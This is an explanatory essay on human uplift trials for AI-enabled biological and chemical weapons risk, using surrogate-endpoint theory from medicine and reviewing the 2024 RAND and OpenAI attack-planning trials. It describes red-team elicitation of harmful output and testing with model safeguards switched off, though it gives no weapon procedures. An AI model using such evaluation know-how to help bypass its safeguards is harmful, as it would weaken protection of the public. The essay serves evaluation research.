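# Human uplift trials as intermediate endpoints for AI-enabled weapons risk

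## What an uplift trial measures, and why it cannot measure attacks

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps people with a task. Researchers give some participants access to the system, give the others only ordinary resources such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do. The uplift is the improvement caused by access. Economists and software engineers run similar experiments to study productivity. In AI safety, the tasks relate to making biological, chemical or other weapons, because researchers worry that an AI system could help someone with bad intentions overcome obstacles that would otherwise have stopped them.

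*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy weapons. Measuring counterfactual assistance requires a trial, because nobody can know how much a model helped people unless they know how similar people would have done without it.

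The word "uplift" is a little unfortunate because it implies that the AI system helps, when the effect can also be zero or negative. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The paper keeps the word but calls it a misnomer, because some studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction.

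### A simple trial

In a hypothetical trial, 200 novices, people with little or no practical laboratory experience, have a month to complete a harmless laboratory procedure with several steps. The outcome is whether each volunteer finishes in that time. Half are randomly assigned to the AI arm, where they can use a chatbot and the internet, and the other 100 to the control arm, where they can use only the internet.

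Most of the trial's value comes from assigning volunteers at random. If they chose for themselves, the most motivated or technically able might pick the chatbot, and a higher success rate among them would be weak evidence that the chatbot helped. Random assignment balances motivation, dexterity and unmeasured traits across both arms, apart from chance differences. If the arms' success rates then differ by more than chance would readily produce, access to the chatbot is the likely cause.

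An uplift trial measures uplift relative to its control arm. Paskov and colleagues found that some teams restrict their controls to basic internet search while others offer them human experts or other software, and the same chatbot would show a different uplift against each. Even internet-only controls are hard to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results, so controls may get AI help without looking for it. Researchers can block all AI, but they then estimate what a chatbot adds to a world without chatbots. Someone deciding whether to release a new model when older ones are already public would instead want controls who have access to the older ones, and would probably see a smaller uplift.

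Before the trial starts, the researchers also name its primary outcome, the one measure by which they will judge it. Here it is the share of volunteers who finish the procedure within the month. This matters because a team that tests eight independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the AI system does nothing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, registered the primary outcome of their 153-person laboratory trial before participants began, and kept the staff who scored the samples from knowing which arm each sample came from. But participants can see whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations of AI become part of any effect the trial finds.

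Some people in the AI arm will hardly use the chatbot. Researchers normally count them in that arm anyway, so the result is the effect of offering access. The effect among people who do use the chatbot is arguably more relevant to a determined attacker, but estimating it takes further assumptions.

### One result, three numbers

Suppose 5 of the 100 controls finish the procedure and 10 of the 100 people with the chatbot do. These numbers are invented.

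The difference is 5 percentage points, or five more successes for every hundred people with access. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which is 10% over 5%, or 2. The odds ratio compares successes with failures in each arm, which gives 10/90 divided by 5/95, or about 2.1. "AI doubled the success rate" and "AI added five points" are both true of this trial, but they leave different impressions.

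The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success rates are low, but not when they are high. If AI raised success from 45% to 90%, the risk ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be 45 percentage points and the odds ratio would be 11. That odds ratio would not mean that people with AI were eleven times as likely to succeed, because they would be only twice as likely.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure, because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. But a ratio hides the starting point. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance and doubling a one-in-ten chance both give a ratio of 2, so estimating how many more people could now do something requires the difference in success rates. The ratio also fails when no control succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the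 resulting infinity as a "novel-capability flag" that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the controls really could not do the task, but it is hard to be sure of that in a small trial. If none of 20 controls succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Chance also affects the invented trial's result. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around the risk ratio of 2 runs from roughly 0.7 to 5.6, so the data are compatible with anything from a chatbot that slightly hinders people to one that makes them five times as likely to succeed. The researchers would need around 430 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling from 5% to 10% (the trial's statistical power). Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm.

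*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence that any sound claim from a trial should fit. For the invented trial, it would read roughly as follows: among novices, assignment to the chatbot caused an estimated doubling (interval 0.7 to 5.6) in the share who finished this procedure over one month, compared with the internet alone; anything broader needs more evidence. This claim covers completion of the procedure and does not extend to attacks.

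### Hard, surrogate and intermediate endpoints

Uplift trials take their vocabulary from medicine, where researchers have long had to decide what to do when they cannot measure the outcome they care about. An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that a trial's statisticians analyse. A hard endpoint is an outcome that matters in itself, such as death. For weapons risk, the hard endpoint is an AI-assisted attack and the harm it does.

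A surrogate endpoint is measured in place of the outcome people care about. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, describes it as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Blood pressure is the classic example. Doctors lower it because trials of many different drugs have shown that doing so prevents strokes.

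An intermediate endpoint is an outcome that researchers can measure earlier and use to predict one that is harder to measure. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) defines an intermediate clinical endpoint as "a measurement of a therapeutic effect that can be measured earlier" than an effect on irreversible morbidity or mortality. Such an endpoint may support accelerated approval of a drug if the FDA considers it "reasonably likely to predict" the drug's effect on those outcomes "or other clinical benefit". One example is exercise tolerance in trials of devices for heart failure, where being able to walk further benefits the patient regardless of any effect on survival.

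Uplift fits this category, though not perfectly. A model's score on a biology quiz is like a blood-pressure reading, since neither is a harm in itself. A person's new ability to make a weapon would alarm a government even if the person never used it, and uplift trials are meant to measure that ability. But participants show their ability on a harmless task, and skill at a harmless task alarms nobody, so the likeness to the heart-failure patient is looser than the shared name suggests. The value of a trial's results therefore depends largely on a condition that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) takes from surrogate-endpoint theory, which is that a stand-in measure supports conclusions about the hard endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint among the very people in question.

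Drug regulators can also check later whether an intermediate endpoint predicted the outcome that matters. When the FDA approved a treatment for preterm labor because it delayed delivery, the company had to study how the children fared in the long term. The agency's draft guidance advises against accelerated approval where a confirmatory trial is infeasible, as it always is when the outcome is an attack.

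### Why an attack cannot be a trial outcome

The most obvious reason a trial cannot measure attacks is ethical. Participants can consent to the risks of a study, but an attack would hurt people who have not consented. Researchers therefore stop well short of hazardous work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) put safety first among the properties of a good trial task, and say that no likely mistake by an untrained participant should produce anything dangerous.

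A trial in which volunteers made a real biological weapon would also be a crime. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars member states from developing these weapons and requires them to prohibit anyone within their territory from doing so.

Even without those problems, attacks would be too rare to count. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out an attack in a given period without AI, and that AI access doubled the rate. Researchers would need about 23 million people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Drug developers face a milder version of this problem, and the FDA notes that companies have used accelerated approval where the events a drug should prevent are infrequent.

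Secrecy also makes attacks hard to study, because a trial depends on knowing what every participant attempted and with what help, and attackers hide both. A failed attempt may leave no trace, and after a successful one, investigators may never learn whether an AI system helped. Researchers cannot recruit the attackers either, so they study students, professionals or other stand-ins. Some trials are secret too. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not intended for publication, for commercial or security reasons.

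### From test scores to attacks

Researchers are left with measures that stop at various distances from an attack. The table runs from the furthest to the nearest.

| Measure | What researchers observe | What is still missing | Is it an uplift trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test scores | An AI system's answers to a fixed set of questions | Any person who uses the answers | No |
| People's answers | Whether participants answer relevant questions correctly | Turning facts into a course of action | Yes, if there is a control arm |
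| Written plans | How good a participant's protocol or plan is | Carrying it out | Yes, if there is a control arm |
| Supervised laboratory work | Whether participants complete a harmless physical procedure | Dangerous materials, the other stages of an attack, the intent | Yes, if there is a control arm |
| Completed attack | The harm itself | Nothing | No, because nobody can run one |

A study is an uplift trial if it compares people with and without AI on the same task, which is possible in any of the three middle rows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates these studies from other evaluations in the same way. Its taxonomy of biological safety evaluations classes benchmarks (fixed tests that are usually automated) and red-team exercises as evaluations of the AI system, and reserves "controlled studies" for effects on what people can do. These studies take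 place on a computer or in a wet lab, where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical materials.

Red-team exercises and uplift trials both involve human participants, so they are easy to confuse. In a red-team exercise, the participants try to get harmful output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that these exercises tend to end once the participants succeed, with no control group to show what the same people could have found by ordinary searching. Some studies combine the two designs. For example, the Forum lists RAND's 2024 attack-planning study as both.

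These measures differ in scope and precision as well as in how closely they resemble an attack. A laboratory trial resembles an attack more closely than a written plan does, but it may test only one step, while the plan may cover every stage from the first idea to release. A laboratory trial with ten participants can also leave more doubt about the size of an effect than a computer-based trial with several hundred.

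Carrying out a written plan in a laboratory takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into writing. Examples include sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. They distinguish knowledge-based uplift, which a trial on paper can detect, from "real uplift", which shows only when someone does the work. Even if an AI system described a technique perfectly, a written test would not show whether a novice could perform it with the system's help.

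Elicitation, which means getting the best help an AI system can give, affects every measure that involves AI. When engineers test a model, they elicit its help with careful prompts and extra tools, often with safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse) switched off. In an uplift trial, the participants do the eliciting, and novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A small uplift can therefore mean either that the system had little help to give or that participants failed to elicit it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest adding a third arm in which the AI system does the task alone. This helps to separate the two explanations when the task is done on a computer, but it is harder to arrange for laboratory work.

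People also get better at elicitation with practice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might well succeed after six months of learning. Another objected that readers confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use a newly released model after a few years of getting used to it. A trial measures the first, but people who worry about releasing a model often want to know the second.

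## What would make uplift a valid stand-in for attacks

An uplift trial can show that people write better attack plans with AI without showing whether more of them would succeed. In an invented example, everyone attempts the same attack without AI. The 10% who write good plans succeed 20% of the time, and the other 90% succeed 2% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%.

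A trial then finds that access to an AI system raises the share of good plans from 10% to 40%. If a good plan helps someone who got it from a chatbot as much as someone who could write it alone, the overall success rate should rise from 3.8% to 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 2% = 9.2%. But good plans may only have marked the people who already had laboratory skill, and the skill may have been what made them succeed. In that case, the additional 30% of the group who get good plans from the AI system still lack the skill and still succeed 2% of the time, so the overall rate stays at 3.8%.

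If r is the success rate of the people who write good plans only because of AI, and nothing else changes, the overall success rate is 3.8% + 0.30 × (r − 2%). The plan-writing trial provides the 0.30 but no information about r.

Checking whether people with better plans succeed more often doesn't settle the matter. Even if plans only reflect skill, 6.5% of the people with good plans in the AI arm succeed, against 2% of those with poor plans, because all the skilled people have good plans. Plan quality predicts success in both arms even though the naive prediction about AI is wrong.

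### Prentice's four criteria

Medical statisticians faced the same problem in drug trials. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed calling a measure a "surrogate" only if a test of the hypothesis that treatment has no effect on the measure is also a valid test of the hypothesis that treatment has no effect on the true endpoint.

Four criteria make this definition usable. In them, Z is the treatment (here, whether someone has AI access), S is the surrogate (plan quality) and T is the true endpoint (a successful attack); f(T | Z) is the probability distribution of T for a given value of Z.

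1. The treatment changes the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment changes the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out the list in this form. Prentice's own paper has the last two items, worded for rates of disease over time, and also requires that the treatment's effects on the surrogate not cancel out.

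The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. If good plans are only a sign of skill, 20% of people with good plans succeed without AI but only 6.5% succeed with it, so the criterion fails because a good plan predicts a different chance of success in each arm.

Which of these conditions must hold depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the fourth criterion holds, a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged must also leave the true endpoint unchanged. A developer relies on this when it calls a model safe because a trial found no uplift, though the trial must also have been large enough to detect uplift. Treating a positive result as a sign of danger also requires the third criterion and Prentice's restriction.

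Buyse and Molenberghs use an artificial dataset to show how the restriction can matter. Each arm has 500 patients, and the surrogate has three grades, which carry a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of the outcome. The treatment moves 200 patients out of the middle grade, half up and half down, so the top grade grows from 150 patients to 250 and the bottom grade from 50 to 150. The outcome still occurs in exactly 280 patients in each arm. An AI system that improved some people's plans and misled others could produce the same pattern. With these numbers, a trial that reported only the share of top-grade plans would show a rise from 30% to 50%, even though the outcome was no more frequent.

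Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Plan quality might likewise be a fair measure of the effect of a laboratory course but a poor measure of the effect of a chatbot, because the course teaches laboratory skills as well as planning.

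The criteria are hard to use in practice, even in medicine. The second requires proof that the treatment affects the true endpoint, and researchers who have that proof no longer need a surrogate. The fourth requires proof that a difference is absent, which a non-significant test cannot provide. Other statisticians tried to replace this criterion with the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, but in one set of cancer trials the estimate was 134%, although a proportion cannot exceed 100%. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice". Prentice was also "somewhat pessimistic", and pointed to a large prevention trial that had improved people's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall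 in heart disease.

### Evidence from many trials

One response was to judge a surrogate by how well it has predicted across many trials, rather than by whether it is valid within a single one. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) sets out a method for this. It plots each past trial i as a point whose coordinates are the treatment's effect on the surrogate (αᵢ) and its effect on the true endpoint (βᵢ), then measures how closely the points follow a line.

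The measure of closeness is R² at the trial level, the share of the variation in the βᵢ that the surrogate results account for. It runs from 0 to 1. When a new trial has measured only the surrogate and found an effect α₀, the simplest version of the method predicts

β₀ = β + b × (α₀ − α),

where α and β are the average effects in the earlier trials and b is the slope of the line. The prediction comes with an interval, and the surrogate is useful only if that interval is narrow enough to separate effects that matter from effects that don't. Buyse and colleagues also compute an individual-level R², which describes how closely the two endpoints go together among patients once the analysis has allowed for treatment and trial. They call a surrogate valid only if both figures are close to 1.

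They tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival. Four points are too few to fit a line reliably, so they treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, which gave them 50. The trial-level R² was about 0.94 and the individual-level R² about 0.89. They also checked a prediction against one of the smaller trials, in which adding a third drug lengthened the typical time to progression by about 28%. The line fitted to the larger trials predicted a gain in survival of about 19%, and the actual gain was about 15%, though the margins of error on all three figures include zero.

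In their other example, a trial for an eye disease that destroys central vision, they asked whether eyesight at six months could stand in for eyesight at one year. They judged both the trial-level R² of 0.69 and the individual-level R² of 0.48 too low. This is discouraging for validating uplift, since the surrogate here was the same eye test on the same patients, taken six months early.

The method needs many trials that measure both endpoints and differ in their patients or treatments. With only one trial, nobody can tell whether the ratio between the effects on the two endpoints would hold elsewhere. The method also sets no threshold for accepting a surrogate. The FDA classes surrogates as candidate, "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, or validated, but *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) notes that no official guideline specifies how much statistical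 evidence a surrogate needs to move up a category.

### Why stand-ins fail

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets collected cases of misleading surrogates and gave four reasons for the failures. One is that a surrogate may not lie on the causal path to the outcome, like the good plans that were only a sign of skill. Another is that it may lie on only one of several paths, and the treatment may not affect the others. An AI system that perfected people's plans would do little for an attacker whose main obstacle was poor laboratory technique.

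A treatment may also affect the outcome in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. Suppose the AI system in the invented example improved people's plans, the better plans helped them succeed, and the system also coached them while they worked, which raised everyone's chance of success by half. Then 13.8% would succeed instead of 9.2%, so the trial of plans would have understated the danger. Uplift trials can therefore understate risk as well as exaggerate it, although people who point out their weaknesses usually have exaggeration in mind.

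The fourth reason is that a treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process, as when a drug is toxic. Similarly, an AI system could give confident but wrong advice, or its developer could notice the conversations and alert the police.

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The FDA had approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed extra beats well. CAST tested whether the drugs kept people alive. It assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if the drugs had already suppressed their extra beats, so the surrogate had improved with treatment in everyone who entered the comparison.

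After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to a summary of the final analysis in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The risk ratio was about 2.4, with roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo. The investigators could not explain the excess deaths.

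It would be a mistake to read CAST too broadly, because evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, is specific to the patients studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* notes that the trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack, and criticizes doctors for applying its result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence.

Statisticians call the general pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Random assignment doesn't prevent this. As *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains, researchers randomize the treatment but not the surrogate, so an unmeasured trait can still influence both the surrogate and the outcome. In an uplift trial, prior skill is an obvious candidate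 for such a trait.

One change to the invented example would produce the paradox. If unskilled people trust a polished plan with a fatal error, and never succeed when they follow it, then r is zero and the overall success rate falls from 3.8% to 3.2%. Yet people in the AI arm with good-looking plans still succeed more often than the others in that arm, 5% against 2%.

Averages can also hide effects on individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case where Prentice's fourth criterion holds for the population but the paradox still arises for individuals. This matters more for attacks than for most drugs, because one person whom AI helps a great deal could cause the harm, regardless of how much it helps the average user.

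### Aducanumab

CAST at least produced a clear result. The decision on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, rested on a surrogate, and the confirming evidence never arrived.

Aducanumab removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identically designed trials, EMERGE (1,638 patients) and ENGAGE (1,647). It stopped both early, when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail, and later analysed the fuller data. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022) report in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* that amyloid fell in both trials, but the clinical results differed. On an 18-point scale of mental and everyday function, patients on the high dose in EMERGE declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo (95% interval 0.09 to 0.69), or 22% less.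 In ENGAGE they declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Protocol changes gave more patients in EMERGE the chance to reach the full dose, which may explain some of the difference between the trials.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. Billy Dunn, director of the agency's neuroscience office, said at the meeting that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to the regulatory news service RAPS. But in June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid, and required Biogen to run a new trial to verify the benefit. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) told the advisers that the agency had concluded that the reduction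 was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

The verifying trial never finished. Biogen (2024) announced it would stop selling the drug and end the trial to free resources for other Alzheimer's treatments, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy.

The evidence for amyloid as a surrogate has improved since then. Two later antibodies that clear it, lecanemab and donanemab, won full approval in 2023 and 2024 after trials in which they slowed patients' decline. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, argue that the whole record supports amyloid as a surrogate. Several of them work for Biogen, but they also include Geert Molenberghs, who helped devise the trial-level method. They count the failed trials of another antibody, gantenerumab, as support because the amount of amyloid it removed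 and its clinical effect fit the pattern from the other drugs. That is fair under the trial-level method, where a small effect on the surrogate should go with a small effect on patients.

The FDA may have been right to accept a reduction in amyloid as a stand-in for slower cognitive decline. The evidence for this now comes mostly from later trials that measured both amyloid and decline, and nobody has a comparable series of studies for uplift and attacks.

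### The Animal Rule

Drug regulators have also had to decide what to accept when the decisive trial is unethical. A treatment for radiation poisoning is one example, since nobody may irradiate volunteers to see whether it saves them. The FDA's Animal Rule, in force since 2002, lets the agency approve such products on evidence from animals if four conditions hold:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does its damage and how the product prevents it.
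- The product works in more than one animal species that should respond as humans do, or in a single species that is well enough understood to predict the human response.
- The endpoint in the animals is clearly related to the benefit that people want, which generally means survival or the prevention of serious illness.
- Data from animals and humans on how the body handles the product allow the agency to choose an effective human dose.

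The company must still test the product's safety in people, and must study its benefit in patients if an emergency makes that possible. In 2015 the FDA used the rule to approve filgrastim, a drug that cancer doctors already used, for people exposed to dangerous doses of radiation.

The rule is a useful model for uplift because it requires several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. An equivalent standard would require researchers to explain which obstacles AI removes and whether those obstacles are what stops attackers. They would have to find the same result in more than one population and on more than one task. They would also have to use an endpoint such as finishing a long harmless procedure instead of describing one. The amount of AI use would correspond to dose, because a participant who has a chatbot for an afternoon gets much less of the treatment than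 an attacker who works with one for a year.

Uplift trials differ greatly from these animal studies, however, because they study humans but don't observe the hard endpoint. The animals receive the real exposure and some die of it, so researchers observe the hard endpoint itself, though in the wrong species.

### Which requirements researchers can test

Researchers cannot meet most of the standard for a valid stand-in when the outcome is an attack. They have a much better chance if they take harmless laboratory work as the outcome and ask whether a computer-based task can stand in for it.

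| Requirement | If the outcome is an attack | If the outcome is harmless laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI access improves the stand-in | Testable now, by any uplift trial | Testable now |
| 2. AI access changes the outcome | Not testable in a trial | Testable now, in a laboratory trial |
| 3. People who do better on the stand-in succeed more often | Hardly testable, because known attacks are so few | Testable now, if the same people do both tasks |
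| 4. People with equal scores succeed equally often with and without AI | Not testable | Partly testable now |
| Effects on the stand-in predict effects on the outcome across trials | Not testable | Testable once enough trials measure both |

In FDA terms, uplift is at most a candidate surrogate for attacks. The FDA judged that reducing amyloid was "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit in Alzheimer's disease. Someone could argue the same for uplift and attacks, but the argument would have to rest on the mechanism by which uplift would lead to attacks.

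The fourth criterion is only partly testable in the laboratory. Researchers cannot simply compare people whose plans are equally good, because someone who wrote a good plan unaided is probably more skilled than someone who needed a chatbot, and a difference in their success could come from skill instead of AI. In a cleaner experiment, researchers could collect good and poor plans for a harmless procedure, assign them at random to novices without AI access, and count how many complete it. If novices with good plans did no better than those with poor ones, plan quality would be little more than a sign of the writer's skill. If they did much better, the experiment would give a rough value for r, at least for that procedure and those novices.

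Even if uplift were shown to be a valid surrogate, it would need to be validated again as AI systems change. Buyse and colleagues argue that variety among trials increases confidence in a surrogate when the relationship stays the same across them, so trials of many different AI systems would help. But Prentice's warning about treatments applies to each system that helps people in a new way. A rating of written plans that predicted laboratory success for people using a text chatbot might miss most of the help from a system that monitors the work through a camera and corrects mistakes as they happen.

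## The attack-planning trials of 2024

OpenAI and the US research institute RAND each published a trial in January 2024, and the two trials set the pattern for measuring uplift from written work. Both randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI system, gave the control group internet access, and had experts score what the participants wrote. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise, without a control group, in which small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack.

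Neither of the 2024 trials found statistically significant uplift. RAND tested two models available in summer 2023, and OpenAI tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, so the scores now matter less than the methods, which later company trials have built on.

### RAND's fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes a trial with 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They worked in 15 teams of three. Each team played a malicious group and had seven weeks to write an operational plan for a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

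Twelve of the teams made up the main comparison. Each was meant to include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, which set out the attackers' aims, target and resources. One team had the internet alone, one had the internet and "LLM A", and one had the internet and "LLM B". Mouton and colleagues assigned both the scenarios and the access at random. They did not name the models, to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one product.

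Four biologists rated each plan's biological feasibility and four security experts rated its operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The judges first scored the plans on their own. They then met for two days, heard the lowest and highest scorers of each plan explain their scores, and scored again. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its two feasibility scores, which penalizes plans that are strong on only one. One team with model A scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

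| Viability (1 to 9) | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the average for the four control teams. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The largest average gain was 0.88 points, in operational feasibility with model A, and it was not significant either (p = 0.14). None of the 12 plans, with or without AI, was good enough to work.

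RAND's summary was that existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The word "measurably" is important because, with only four control teams, one unusual team can determine whether a result is positive or negative. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. Without that scenario, model A's average lead of 0.12 points becomes a deficit of 0.25.

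Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of access from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so an observed difference had to exceed roughly 1.0 point to be significant. But if the models had truly added 1.0 point, the trial would have had only about an even chance of a significant result. For the usual 80% chance, the true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points, or 40% of the controls' average score. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large uplift from these models but weak evidence about a moderate one.

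The models also had their safeguards on. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most teams using it fell back on the internet. Model B answered more readily but slowly, and some of its users lost time checking its answers. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of a model and its refusals. That is the right quantity for assessing a product as released, but it is weak evidence of what the same model could do for someone who had removed the safeguards.

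### The three extra teams

Three further teams worked on scenario 3, all with a model. Two of them, the "crimson cells", had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One scored 2.12 with model A and the other scored 1.25 with model B, the third-lowest and lowest scores of all 15 plans. The third team, the "black cell", was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added it because the other teams were struggling to get useful help. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all.

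Judging by the chat logs, the black cell's result does not show that skilled users get more out of a model. Its members did well on biology mainly because they read the published research carefully, and they did not rely on the model for their central tactics. The cell's score is also slightly inflated. Only four experts rated the plan, and it did not go through the formal discussion, after which the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average. A drop of half a point would have put the black cell at about 4.7, below the best of the ordinary teams.

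The results of these three teams can't be used to measure uplift, because no internet-only team had the same make-up as any of them. Three teams faced the same scenario with model B, yet their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition appeared to be a greater source of variation than model access, and recommended using more teams with more standardized skills.

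### OpenAI's hundred individuals

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants, who worked for much less time. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, though most needed about three.

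Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The other outcome measures were the time taken and how difficult the participants found the task.

| Average gain with GPT-4 (10-point scale) | Experts | Students |
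|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant in OpenAI's analysis, and the other three measures showed no clear effect. The company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

The experts gained more than the students, but the trial cannot isolate the effect of expertise because the groups also differed in their models' safeguards and their practice with AI. For security reasons, only the experts received a research version of GPT-4 meant to answer without refusing. The students used the public version, and about 10% of their conversations contained a refusal, against about 1% of the experts'. Around half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did.

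### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI compared the two arms on every measure, for every task, in both groups. That makes as many as 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests, enough for two or three false alarms on average at the 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/50 = 0.001. No difference met the corrected threshold. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference and made no correction.

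Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the footnote contained the right analysis. He said the correction is for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but this study had an obvious one from the start, that a language model makes people more accurate. He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance.

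The coin comparison is too generous because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the better biologists happened to land in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task. Marcus's main point is stronger, since total accuracy is the natural summary of what the study was about. But OpenAI's report doesn't mention choosing total accuracy as the primary outcome before seeing the data, and picking one measure afterwards is a mild version of what the correction is meant to prevent. Marcus called for a repeat with more experts and a single preregistered test.

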